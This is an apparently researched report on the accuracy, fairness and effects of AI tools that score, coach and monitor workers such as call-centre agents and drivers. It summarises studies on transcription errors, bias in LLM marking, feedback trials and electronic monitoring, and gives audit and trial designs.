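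In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between standard accents and the accent that the systems handled worst in each set showed a statistically significant decline over that period in only two of the eight. Using the worst accent gives a bleaker picture than an average would, but it better reflects what a worker with that accent faces.

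Speech recognition has higher error rates for people with speech impairments. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies of dysarthria, a weakness in the muscles used for speaking, in which word error rates often exceeded 30% for moderate cases and 60% for severe ones. With stuttering, it is also unclear what the correct transcript would be. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) gives two possible outputs for one short recording, "and I got it" and a version that keeps the repetitions. A tool that scores calls for fluency would give the two very different scores.

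Word errors do not always lead to lost marks. A language model can often work out a garbled sentence from its context, but keyword matching cannot. Suppose a criterion requires an exact ten-word disclosure, and each word has an independent chance of error equal to the average rate in the table. The software would transcribe the whole phrase correctly 48% of the time for a general American speaker and 22% of the time for a Scottish one. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real errors cluster and scripted phrases may be easier to recognise. But an employer that requires exact phrases is still using the method most sensitive to accent.

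Many union representatives in eight British call centres suggested to Pannini and Benassi that the scoring software might be sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse staff. They had no measurements to support this, and managers and outside developers typically told staff that only the technical content of a call counted. But scores based only on content could still be unfair if the software takes that content from a faulty transcript.

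### How well AI marks conversations

Even with a perfect transcript, the software can mark a call wrongly. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models for Dialpad, which sells call-centre software. The models answered 1,036 yes/no quality questions about 187 real calls. The best matched the stored answer 88% of the time and the worst 73%. On questions about whether the agent had completed a particular step, such as verifying the caller's identity, the match rate ranged from 75% to 88%.

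At 88%, a call scored on 50 criteria would contain six wrong marks on average, and only about one call in 600 would have none. These figures may be too pessimistic for two reasons. Most of the models were small or cheap, and a stronger one may do better, though an employer that scores every call has a reason to choose a cheap model. Nobody documented how people produced the stored answers, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in those answers.

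Some models report how confident they are in each answer. Three of them were right 91% to 96% of the time when they reported at least 90% confidence. An employer could accept scores at that confidence level and have a person review the rest. In the same tests, when a customer's request matched none of the listed categories, eight of nine specialised models recognised this only 6% to 27% of the time and otherwise forced the request into a category. Accuracy figures can hide this weakness. A scoring tool may similarly score a call on a criterion that does not apply to it, so a buyer should include such calls in its tests.

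Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for Observe.AI, another vendor, tested whether marks change when only irrelevant details of a transcript change. They altered copies of 3,000 real transcripts, for example by changing the agent's name, and had 18 models mark both versions on yes/no questions. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the marks flipped, depending on the model.

Changing the agent's gender flipped 6.8% of marks. Changing a name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0%, and adding cultural or linguistic cues to the name raised this to 9.7%. Giving the model old coaching notes about the agent, such as "needs more empathy", had the largest effect, flipping 16.4%. If a tool uses past coaching notes when it marks new calls, a worker's old reputation can therefore keep affecting their marks regardless of how they now handle calls. The obvious remedy is to keep those notes out of the model's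 input.

A flip can go in either direction, so these rates do not prove that the models gave women or minorities lower marks. Some flips also come from inconsistency between runs. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most consistent model overall, changed 1.3% of its marks when given the same transcript again and 5.4% when a detail was changed. DeepSeek R1 changed about 9% when given the same transcript again. Both models are old as of late 2026, and a newer one may do better, but the same test works on any model. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

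Human markers are a less reliable standard than they seem. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who marked conversations for conflict resolution and project management reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice. A language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Model and human labels matched more closely in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. They agreed more than 85% of the time, with a kappa above 0.8. In one disagreement, a customer opened with "Hello" and asked why a promotion did not work. The model labelled the mood neutral, while the human marker saw mild frustration.

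How consistently a conversation can be scored depends heavily on the criterion. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and several language models mark 200 text conversations in which one person offered another support. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or encouraged the other person to say more (0.69), but much less on whether the supporter showed understanding (0.43). The models' agreement with the experts followed a similar pattern. In an employer's rubric, two people are therefore more likely to agree on "asked what the customer had already tried" than on "showed empathy".

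### Inferring emotions

Software that infers feelings from the voice has the weakest evidence behind it. Published systems often report accuracy above 90%, and Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, investigated why they do worse in use. Developers commonly split their recordings at random, so the same people appear in both the training data and the test, and a model can do well by recognising their voices. When the two researchers retested 21 combinations of model and dataset on speakers the model had never heard, as an employer's staff and customers would be, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points.

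An accuracy figure needs checking because it can vary widely with the formula used to calculate it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) compared three open-source systems on real conversations instead of actors' voices. One of them, emotion2vec+, was 24.2%, 55.4%, 85.1% or 90.6% accurate, depending on the formula. The study was a small pilot, but a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the four figures. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), a model did considerably worse on women's voices than on men's in two test sets, probably because men dominated its training data.

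Camera software can mistake squinting for anger because it detects movements, such as a lowered brow, and a driver squinting into low sun lowers their brow as much as an angry driver does. European law bans most emotion recognition at work, but buyers elsewhere still need to ask for test results from real working conditions, on speakers or faces that weren't in the training data, broken down by staff group.

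### When the marks are right and the score is still wrong

Scores could still be faulty even if the software made no transcription errors or misjudgements. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 122 studies of digital surveillance for a 2025 report. According to HR Dive's summary of the report, some tools use flawed productivity benchmarks or leave out part of the job, which exposes workers to poor evaluations, lower pay or dismissal.

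Differences in the work often cause such errors. Suppose a city driver passes 200 junctions a day and brakes hard at one in 100, while a suburban driver passes 40 and brakes hard at one in 40. The city driver records two events a day and the suburban driver one, although the city driver is less than half as likely to brake hard at any given junction. Night shifts, complaint lines and stores next to a football ground distort scores in the same way. An employer can compare only workers who face similar conditions or, if that is impractical, estimate how many events a typical worker would have had on the same route and score the worker on the difference. Both methods need data on conditions, which the tool may not collect.

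Software can also mark a safe act as a fault, such as braking hard for a child. Over thousands of miles, a driver with many hard brakes probably follows too closely, so the total may be worth discussing with the driver. A single event is weak evidence of unsafe driving until someone has watched the road footage. If the driver automatically loses points for each event, they have a reason to brake later. Call scoring can make the same mistake, for example by deducting points when an agent interrupts a customer who is about to read out a full card number.

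Workers also learn what the software counts and, without being dishonest, may improve those numbers at the expense of the job. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to aim at it. The Amazon worker who scanned ten copies of a book before shelving any of them did no harm. But an agent whose target is short handling time can transfer a difficult caller or end the call before the problem is solved. Either choice shortens the agent's average and leaves the next agent with an angrier customer.

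When some workers raise their scores by avoiding hard calls, the ranking becomes unfair as well as inaccurate, because a colleague who keeps taking those calls will fall in it. Adding criteria helps less than it seems to, since workers can learn to game those too. It is better to keep some measures out of the score and check whether they improve when the score does.

### How to audit a tool

Before a score has any consequences for workers, the employer can audit it as follows, ideally with worker representatives. The audit takes a spreadsheet and a few days of reviewers' time.

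To check the software's marks, the employer should draw about 200 calls at random from all the scored calls. Checking only the calls that workers appeal would miss every wrong pass, and every wrong fail that workers didn't contest. Two people should mark each call from the audio, without seeing the software's marks or each other's. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) used a similar design on calls handled by AI voice agents, and gave three human markers the same definitions as the LLM judges. If the two reviewers cannot agree on a criterion, the employer should rewrite or drop it, because software can't mark it correctly either.

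When people and software disagree, the software may be right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, 2026), models and trained people labeled teachers' messages to an AI platform. The models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other, but an outside expert who didn't know the source of the labels preferred the two sets about equally. So a third reviewer should settle disagreements without knowing which score came from the software.

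Overall accuracy can mislead here. In this illustrative result for one criterion, the software is right on 188 of 200 calls, or 94%.

| | Reviewers: agent missed the step | Reviewers: agent did the step |
|---|---|---|
| Software: missed | 8 | 10 |
| Software: done | 2 | 180 |

But the software failed agents for missing the step 18 times, and 10 of those fails were wrong. A manager who acts on these fails will be wrong more often than right. This can happen when nearly all agents do the step properly, because even a small error rate among many good calls can produce more false alarms than correct fails. For every criterion, the audit should therefore report the share of the software's fails that the reviewers upheld.

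Groups may have different average scores because they handle different calls, so it is better to compare their false-fail rates. Of the steps that reviewers say the agent did, the false-fail rate is the share that the software marked as missed. Suppose this rate is 5% for one group and 12% for another, based on 300 such steps in each. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so a 7-point gap is unlikely to be chance, provided the steps come from many workers and not just two or three. A sample of 200 calls will seldom include enough from a small group, so the employer may have to sample more of that group's calls.

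Employers may not hold data on accent, disability or ethnicity, and staff may not want to supply it. The audit can instead measure the transcription's word error rate and the number of false fails for each worker, using half an hour of audio that a person has transcribed. Worker representatives can then see who has the worst figures. The Observe.AI method adds an inexpensive test, in which the auditor submits 100 transcripts twice unchanged, to learn how often marks change by themselves, and then once more with only the agent's name altered.

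**A score can be tested against outcomes the tool did not see.** For call handlers, these could be repeat contacts within a week or complaints that the company upheld. For drivers, they could be collisions per thousand miles, and for kitchen staff, remade orders. An employer can rank workers on similar work by one month's scores, then compare the next month's outcomes for the top and bottom quarters. If the bottom quarter does no worse, the score is measuring something other than job performance. Collisions are rare, so a small fleet will need the vendor's evidence from many customers. Repeating the comparison over time also reveals gaming, because scores will rise while repeat contacts stay the same.

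An employer can check whether rankings hold from month to month. Suppose agents' true averages differ with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 3 calls per agent each month, the correlation between one month's scores and the next should be only about 0.18, so the ranking is mostly luck. With 200 calls, it should be about 0.93. If an employer has 200 calls per agent and finds a correlation of 0.5, something besides the agents is moving the scores, such as a change in the mix of calls or an update to the model.

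A stable ranking is weak evidence that scores are accurate or fair, because a tool that marks workers down for their accent will do so every month. Employers still need to compare scores between groups, and to repeat the comparison whenever the vendor changes the speech recogniser or the model.

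## Measuring whether AI feedback improves work

An accurate score helps workers only if the feedback based on it makes them better at the job. Feedback often fails to do this, with or without AI. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) recounts a 1996 analysis in which Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 results from earlier studies. They found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in 38% of cases. They thought the difference depended on where feedback directs people's attention. It tends to work better when people think about how to do the task than when they think about themselves and how others see them.

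An AI coaching tool can measure a worker's performance, give the worker advice, and make their human coach better informed. Vendors sell these functions together, so a fall in handling time after a firm installs the software does not show which of them caused it, or whether any did. Field studies can partly separate their effects by comparing workers who received different combinations.

### Showing workers their own figures

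Bernstein and Li studied mechanics at an American gas utility who repair leaks and appliances at customers' homes. Software in their trucks and computers already sorted each working day into productive time, support time such as training and vehicle upkeep, and nonproductive time. Only supervisors could see the figures, which they discussed with the mechanics every day. In 4 of the company's 11 work centres, chosen at random, 31 mechanics began receiving a daily email linking to the figures for everyone in their centre. The other 92 mechanics carried on as before.

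Over 65 days, nonproductive time fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the control group, which is 11% of its earlier level, or about 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. Productive time rose by 2.7 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. A research assistant who spent a week as an apprentice heard one mechanic describe the effect as "conform, not excel". Another explained that colleagues notice a high nonproductive figure, but nobody comments on a middling productive one.

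The effect depended on how much support mechanics felt they got from their supervisor. Among those who had said in a survey beforehand that they got little, nonproductive time fell by 16% and productive time rose by 16%. Those with supportive supervisors showed no clear change. This suggests that direct access to data can partly make up for a poor supervisor, but only half the mechanics answered the survey, so the subgroups are small.

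With only four treated centres, a local event such as a change of dispatcher could be mistaken for an effect of the data. The mechanics could also see each other's figures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning about one's own work from the effect of knowing that colleagues can see it. Conditions were unusually safe for the mechanics, who belonged to a union and had helped choose the measures. Promotion depended mainly on length of service, and bonuses, which were based on company-wide results, came to at most 2.5% of pay. Workers who fear for their jobs might react quite differently to the same email.

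### Adding a conversation with a supervisor

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in commercial vehicles that compared an automatic signal with a conversation. The researchers ran it for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research body. They fitted cameras and motion sensors to 315 vehicles at two companies, one in local trucking and one serving oil and gas operations, and collected data for about two years.

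During one period, a light in the cab flashed yellow or red when a driver braked, cornered or swerved hard. During another, drivers had the light and also met with a supervisor to watch clips of their risky driving and discuss how to drive more safely. A control group received no feedback.

To measure results, the system randomly picked one clip per vehicle per day from those triggered by sudden movement. The vendor's trained observers checked each clip for about 60 behaviours, such as texting or running a stop sign, and scored its severity from 0 to 4. The main outcome was the number of clips that scored 3 or 4.

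| Comparison | Difference in the odds of risky driving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lights alone against control | 14% lower | 49% lower to 43% higher |
| Lights and coaching against control | 48% lower | 67% to 18% lower |
| Lights and coaching against lights alone | 39% lower | 57% to 14% lower |

Coaching clearly added something. The interval for lights alone includes both a large benefit and some harm, so the result doesn't show that lights do nothing, though it is often read that way.

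Risky driving also declined in the control group, which is a reason to distrust before-and-after figures. Bell and colleagues review two earlier studies of coaching with video that reported reductions of 37% to 60% in risky driving or incidents, but neither study had a control group. A buyer who sees such a figure in a vendor's case study should ask how much drivers without the product improved over the same months.

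The trial's measure also has a weakness, because drivers can learn to "drive softer" and trigger the camera less often while still using a phone at the wheel. The vendor normally adjusts its triggers to allow for this, but the researchers left them fixed to keep the measure consistent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people who drove more smoothly but were still texting. The vendor did not score collisions, because of liability concerns, so the trial does not show that coaching prevented crashes. In a later summary for employers, NIOSH recommends pairing monitoring with video coaching but also asks whether drivers who brake hard more often have more crashes.

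A driver who knows that the supervisor will watch the clip has a reason to be careful even if the supervisor's coaching is useless. Separating the effect of the advice from the effect of the supervisor's authority would have required a group coached by someone with no authority over the drivers.

### Giving the AI's analysis to a trainer

*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to what vendors of AI coaching tools promise. It followed 147 call-centre agents at a large financial company in Western Europe through 187,839 calls in 2023. All but the most experienced agents had a one-to-one session with a trainer about every two weeks. The trainer used to prepare by choosing three of the agent's calls and writing a report on them. In interviews, trainers and agents both said the three calls were often unrepresentative,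 and some sessions turned into arguments about the trainer's choice of calls.

The company then gave trainers an AI analysis of every call, produced by a classifier that applied labels the company had defined in advance. It recorded the topic, the time spent speaking, silent and on hold, and habits of speech such as filler words ("um"), diminutives ("sec") and hedges ("maybe"). Trainers saw the results on a dashboard and decided what to pass on to agents. Agents had no access to the dashboard, but trainers showed them some charts of their progress.

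Each of the five teams had its own trainer. Two teams started on 1 May, two more on 17 July, and the fifth only on 1 November, after the study period had ended. The staggered start let the researchers use difference-in-differences. If average handling time falls from 700 to 620 seconds in a team that has started and from 600 to 580 in a team that has not, the estimated effect is the extra fall, 80 − 20 = 60 seconds. The method assumes that both teams would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the trends did not differ significantly before the rollout.

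The estimated fall was 61 seconds from an average of 636, or just under 10%. Agents who had been there for up to four months improved by 131 seconds (17%), and longer-serving agents by 41 seconds (7%). Shorter speaking time accounted for about half of the overall gain and shorter holds for more than a third.

The newer agents appear to have really learned something. On the two call topics that each agent had previously found hardest, new agents became 149 seconds faster, compared with 63 seconds on other topics, and the second figure could be due to chance. A trainer who can filter a few hundred calls by topic can discover that an agent struggles with calls about unemployment, which made up only 1% of the total and would rarely turn up in a sample of three. In a simpler version of the analysis, the overall effect also grew from about 60 seconds in the first month to about 120 later, whereas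 a novelty effect would tend to wear off.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Customer ratings rose by 0.44 from an average of 8.2, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level, and customers rated only about 7% of calls. The rise came from new agents, while ratings for longer-serving agents fell by 0.30, a change that could be due to chance. The company did not record how many problems agents solved, on the grounds that staff eventually resolve virtually all of them, so the study cannot rule out that some calls became shorter because problems were left unsolved and customers had to call again.

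The company treated filler words as a fault, and after the rollout the share of longer-serving agents' calls containing them was about 4 percentage points lower. But agents whose calls contained more filler words had higher customer ratings, after allowing for the other two habits. This is only a correlation, and a relaxed manner may explain both the filler words and the ratings. Still, the coaching criteria may have led trainers to spend part of their time correcting something that customers did not mind.

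#### How much five teams can show

The main weakness is that the company introduced the tool team by team, and there were only five teams, but the researchers calculated their margins of error as if each agent were a separate test. Agents on the same team share a trainer, and a trainer who happened to improve that summer would make the whole team faster.

Similarity among teammates could make the estimated effect less certain. A standard correction for teams of about 29 multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + 28 × r, where r is the share of the unexplained variation that teammates have in common. If r is 0.05, the variance is 2.4 times as large and the margin of error grows by about 55%, which would widen the 95% range for the effect from roughly 21–101 seconds to roughly 0–120. The true value of r is unknown, and the correction is rough with so few teams.

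Other results make a coincidence less likely. Teams that started on different dates and at different sites improved by similar amounts. The estimate also held when the comparison group changed. This mattered because 72% of the fifth team were highly experienced agents outside the normal training programme, and leaving them out gave a fall of 65 seconds. So a benefit is likely, though its size is less certain than "10%" suggests.

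The gain required neither live prompts nor a personal dashboard, so an employer cannot cite this study as evidence for either. It was also achieved with a former agent deciding which findings were worth raising. Because the agents could not see the data, they could not check the analysis for errors, which is an argument for giving them access under written rules.

The software analysed the calls of all five teams throughout the study, so being recorded cannot explain why some teams improved more than others. However, agents in the coached teams may have taken more care once they realised that their trainer now knew about every call.

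### Letting the software write the advice

An older experiment tested AI feedback delivered without a coach. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed a one-month trial at an Asian financial company whose call centre collected overdue loan payments. The 265 participants were recent recruits aged 18 to 22. Each made 100 calls a day and received a daily email that quoted their mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

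The company randomly varied whether an AI system or an experienced manager wrote the feedback. It also randomly varied whether the email attributed the feedback to the AI or to a manager, so some attributions were false. Both kinds of feedback covered five calls a day and had the same format. The AI system, which predated today's language models, transcribed calls, compared them with examples of good practice, and retrieved recommendations from a company database.

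The table shows the average amount that employees in each group collected per day, in local currency.

| | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received human feedback, averaged over whether the feedback was labeled as coming from AI or a human. Employees who believed that the feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a human, averaged over who actually wrote it.

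The AI's emails identified about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for each mistake. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign of higher quality. They also report that employees with AI feedback corrected more mistakes, but they counted a mistake as corrected if it was flagged in the first week and absent from the feedback in the fourth. The AI flagged about twice as many mistakes, so more could be counted as corrected. The amount of money collected is better evidence, since neither the AI nor the managers set it.

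Every group received feedback, so the experiment does not show how much better AI feedback is than none. It also measured success only from the lender's side. The feedback discouraged insults and vague information, which helps borrowers too, but a more persuasive collector may also get money from people who need it for rent. The human resources department decided promotions and dismissals, and the managers who gave feedback were there only to train. The result may not carry over to a tool that informs disciplinary decisions.

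### What the experiment implies for honesty with staff

Employees who received AI feedback under a manager's name did best, collecting 6.0% more than those who knew the feedback came from AI. An employer might conclude from these figures that it should use AI feedback without telling employees.

The fairest comparison is between the two groups that the company did not deceive about the source of their feedback. In these groups, employees who received AI feedback collected 6.9% more than those who received a manager's feedback. An employer that is honest about using AI thus keeps about half of the gain it would get by deceiving employees.

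The experiment also does not capture the main risk of concealment, that staff may find out. The company had to keep its secret for only a month, and it already forbade employees to share feedback with each other. An employer using such a system for years would depend on nobody comparing emails. If staff discovered the deception, they might stop believing the managers' real feedback too.

Employees who thought the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues describe these reactions as a bias, since the company was using AI to train staff, not to replace them. But they acknowledge that call-centre workers have a valid concern, citing a report that 25% of operators were considering replacing human agents with AI. Employers can address this concern better by making a commitment on jobs than by hiding their use of AI.

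Disclosure in this trial was one line naming the AI system. Nobody tested an explanation of what the system does, who sees the results and what the company will not use them for. The penalty appeared only among the newest recruits, and the researchers found no clear effect among employees with at least four months' service. Attitudes may have changed since, because few of these employees would have used a chatbot like the ones more than a billion people use now.

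Tong and colleagues suggested giving AI feedback to experienced staff and human feedback to novices. Fouarge and colleagues found that novices gained most from AI analysis, but in their study a human trainer presented it. Together, these results favour having a trainer deliver the feedback to new staff and tell them that software analysed the calls.

### Strong, weak and average workers

In a 2021 *Journal of Marketing* study of sales agents, Luo, Qin, Fang and Qu found that middle-ranked agents gained the most from AI coaching. The weakest agents had trouble absorbing so much feedback, and the strongest were the most averse to taking it from a machine. The weakest agents improved more when the researchers limited the feedback, and combining AI and human coaches worked better than using either alone.

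This makes the 24 mistakes per email in the debt-collection trial look less like a pure advantage, and it may also explain why novices did so well in the European call centre. Fouarge and colleagues point out that workers who do not use the AI themselves are less exposed to information overload, and a trainer could pick two problems out of twenty.

### Language models as coaches

Unlike any of these systems, language models can play the customer and then comment on the conversation. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested whether an AI coach's personal feedback improved how people respond to someone with a problem. Participants received the coach's feedback, a training video, both, or neither.

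The video raised scores for empathic communication by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.98 would lift an average person to about the 84th percentile. Participants with the AI coach encouraged the other person to say more and were less likely to dismiss emotions or turn the conversation to themselves.

These are large effects, and practice appeals to workers because they can make mistakes without harming a customer or being watched by a manager. But the experiment measured performance in its own workplace and personal scenarios, and people may not use the skill as well when callers are waiting. The coach also taught people to give less advice. This suits a conversation with an upset friend, but someone who phones about a wrong bill wants advice. An employer that copied these criteria into a call-centre tool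 could train agents to sympathise with callers without helping them.

### Live assistants that suggest answers

Some of the best-known evidence on AI in customer service concerns live assistants, which suggest what to say while the customer is waiting, rather than tools that coach workers afterwards. Coaching is meant to change what the worker can do next time, whereas a live assistant can raise performance even if the worker learns nothing.

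In the leading study, published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an assistant based on a GPT model helped technical-support agents resolve more problems per hour, with the largest gains among less skilled and less experienced staff. Fouarge and colleagues note that the assistant slightly harmed the performance of the most able agents who followed its suggestions. They also note that it cut chat time by 8.5%, close to their own 9%. The 8.5% is the effect of help during the chat, while the 9% is the effect of training between calls.

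*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger trial run by the retailer Alibaba. Two of the six researchers work for the company. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Agents could send, edit or ignore the draft. The four-week trial covered about 2.56 million chats.

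Agents with the assistant identified the problem 8.2% faster, saving about three seconds, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% on average, did not change. These averages include agents who had the assistant but seldom used it. Agents took up its suggestions in only about 22% of chats.

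With the assistant, top-rated agents' ratings fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These agents used its suggestions less than others did, so blind trust in the AI is an unlikely cause. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the researchers found that top performers who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly. A 2026 model would probably draft better answers than Alibaba's did in early 2024, but it might still interrupt a skilled worker's routine.

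Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, so the treated agents did not go back to working without it, which would have shown how much they had learned. The assistant did seem to speed up agents' replies in later stages of the chat, when it no longer made suggestions. That could be because the agents had learned from it or because the chat had started well.

Another trial may help show whether workers learn from AI tools. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026), registered in May 2026, studies a large technology firm that randomly gave sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say. Bloom and Moore plan to test whether gains come from workers improving or from less productive workers leaving. Departures alone can improve a team's average. If nine agents average 600 seconds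 per call and a tenth averages 900, the team averages 630. If the slowest agent resigns, the average drops to 600, an improvement of nearly 5% although nobody has become faster. The registration contains no results.

### Measurement, advice or the human coach

A study can only show the effect of whatever differed between the groups it compared. The designs described above differ in useful ways.

| Study | What both sides of the comparison had | What only one side had |
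|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Li | Time tracking and daily talks with a supervisor | Direct access to the whole centre's figures |
| Bell and colleagues, lights against control | Recording in the vehicle | A warning light |
| Bell and colleagues, coaching against lights | Recording and a warning light | Video sessions with a supervisor |
| Fouarge and colleagues | AI analysis of every call | A trainer who used the analysis |
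| Tong and colleagues | A daily email about five calls | AI in place of a manager as the writer |
| Ni and colleagues | The usual support tools | Suggested answers during the chat |

The evidence is weakest for measurement alone. The mechanics who saw their figures reduced the time that looked bad but did not clearly increase the time that earned money, and the effect of warning lights was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Measurement may still be useful, since coaches in the other studies depended on it. But little evidence supports buying dashboards while cutting coaching time.

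The evidence for AI advice is stronger. In the debt-collection trial, the number of calls, the format and the delivery method were the same, so the 12.9% gain came from what the AI wrote. The gain could have come from the amount of advice or its quality, because the AI's emails pointed out more mistakes and made more suggestions.

The human coach appears to matter most in the driving trial, where sessions with a supervisor reduced the odds of risky driving by a further 39%. That figure combines the effects of the supervisor's advice, encouragement and authority. In the call-centre study, trainers coached workers throughout, and the AI analysis changed the information they had. The study shows that AI analysis can improve human coaching, but not that the trainers were necessary, since no team received the analysis without a trainer.

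None of these comparisons tests AI advice alone against the same advice delivered by a person. The debt-collection trial comes close, but it varied only the name on an email. The 5.4% penalty for naming the AI is therefore a rough guide to the value of believing that a human wrote the feedback, but not much of a guide to the value of talking to one.

### Running a trial before buying

An employer can get some evidence of whether a tool improves work by testing it on its own staff for a few months. The simplest useful design randomly assigns workers to three groups. One keeps the existing coaching, another receives the software's advice directly, and the third gets advice from a coach who uses the software's analysis. Nobody's pay or job should depend on the scores during the trial, both for fairness and because workers who feel threatened may try to raise their scores rather than do better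 work.

A common rule is that each group in a trial needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² workers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, where s is the standard deviation between workers. If agents' average handling times have a standard deviation of 100 seconds, detecting a difference of 30 seconds takes about 178 agents per group. Adjusting for each agent's average before the trial reduces this to about 64 if averages before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.8. A restaurant with 20 staff cannot run such a trial alone, but a chain or a vendor with many customers can, and a small buyer can ask the vendor for the results.

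Assigning workers individually makes the best use of a small sample, but a coach who learns from the software's analysis of one worker may give better advice to workers in the other groups. That would make the tool look less effective than it is. Assigning whole teams avoids this but brings back the problem of having too few teams. Where possible, each coach should work with only one group, and each group should have several coaches.

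The employer should choose the outcomes in advance and include at least one that the tool does not score. It should count everyone who started, including those who leave, and report new and experienced workers separately. At the end, it can switch the feedback off for a random half of the workers who received it. If their performance falls back within weeks, the tool was working as a reminder or as pressure, and the employer would have to keep monitoring people indefinitely to keep the gain.

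## Weighing what constant monitoring does to workers

An employer that coaches workers with software also has to record them. Trials of AI feedback show little about how the recording harms workers, because in most trials the employer recorded the comparison group too. Psychologists have studied monitoring by itself since the 1980s, often by comparing people who are monitored electronically with people who aren't.

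### How to read a pooled correlation

Most of this research reports correlations (r), which measure how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means monitored workers are on average as stressed as other workers, and a positive r means they are more stressed.

A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many studies, giving larger studies more weight. If a study of 100 people finds r = 0.30 and a study of 900 finds r = 0.10, the average weighted by size is (100 × 0.30 + 900 × 0.10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.12. Some researchers then adjust the average upwards, because random error in stress questionnaires weakens the measured correlation.

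Suppose an employer monitors half of a large workforce and stress scores follow a bell curve. With r = 0.11, about 59 in 100 monitored workers would be more stressed than the typical unmonitored worker, compared with 50 if there were no link. With r = 0.27, about 71 would be.

Surveys may find a correlation between monitoring and stress because employers monitor most closely the jobs that were already stressful. In an experiment, researchers choose at random whom to monitor, so a correlation reflects an effect of the monitoring.

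### Slightly more stress and no better work

Two teams published meta-analyses on monitoring in 2022, one led by Daniel Ravid, a management researcher now at the University of New Mexico. His team combined studies of more than 23,000 people in laboratories and in workplaces that included call centres, offices and police patrols. They found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and every type of monitoring tended to increase stress, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

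Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples from 63 studies. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.17) and slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10). Its correlation with performance was −0.01, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.03, which rules out a large average gain. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more of the behaviour employers hope it will prevent, such as loafing (0.09). This may be because people who feel distrusted retaliate, or because employers watch more closely where staff already misbehave.

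*Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024), a review of several strands of research, also concluded that monitoring has a neutral effect on performance and small links to strain and poorer attitudes to the job. The three findings are not independent, though, because the two meta-analyses drew on much the same literature and König co-wrote one of them.

An average of zero could mean that monitoring does nothing, or that it helps in some places and does harm in others. König favours the second explanation, and the spread of results supports it. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies. If those correlations follow a bell curve, about one setting in seven has a correlation above 0.1 and nearly one in five has one below −0.1. For stress the standard deviation is 0.18, so monitoring would be associated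 with less stress in roughly a quarter of settings.

An older review, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021), found similarly mixed results. Of 20 studies of performance, nine found that monitoring helped, four that it hurt and seven that it had no effect. On stress, 13 studies found harm and two found a benefit. The tally counts small and large studies equally, so it is no guide to the size of an effect. But seven of the 20 performance studies found that monitoring worked less well when the task was difficult, which would matter for an employer choosing between monitoring routine billing calls and monitoring complaints.

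Workers may also get used to being watched. König told Scientific American that people might briefly improve and then revert to their normal routines, and pointed to growing evidence that body cameras make little long-term difference to how police officers behave.

### Where monitoring comes with feedback

The overall averages mix very different situations. Siegel and colleagues grouped the studies in several ways, and the table shows the pooled correlation with monitoring in each group.

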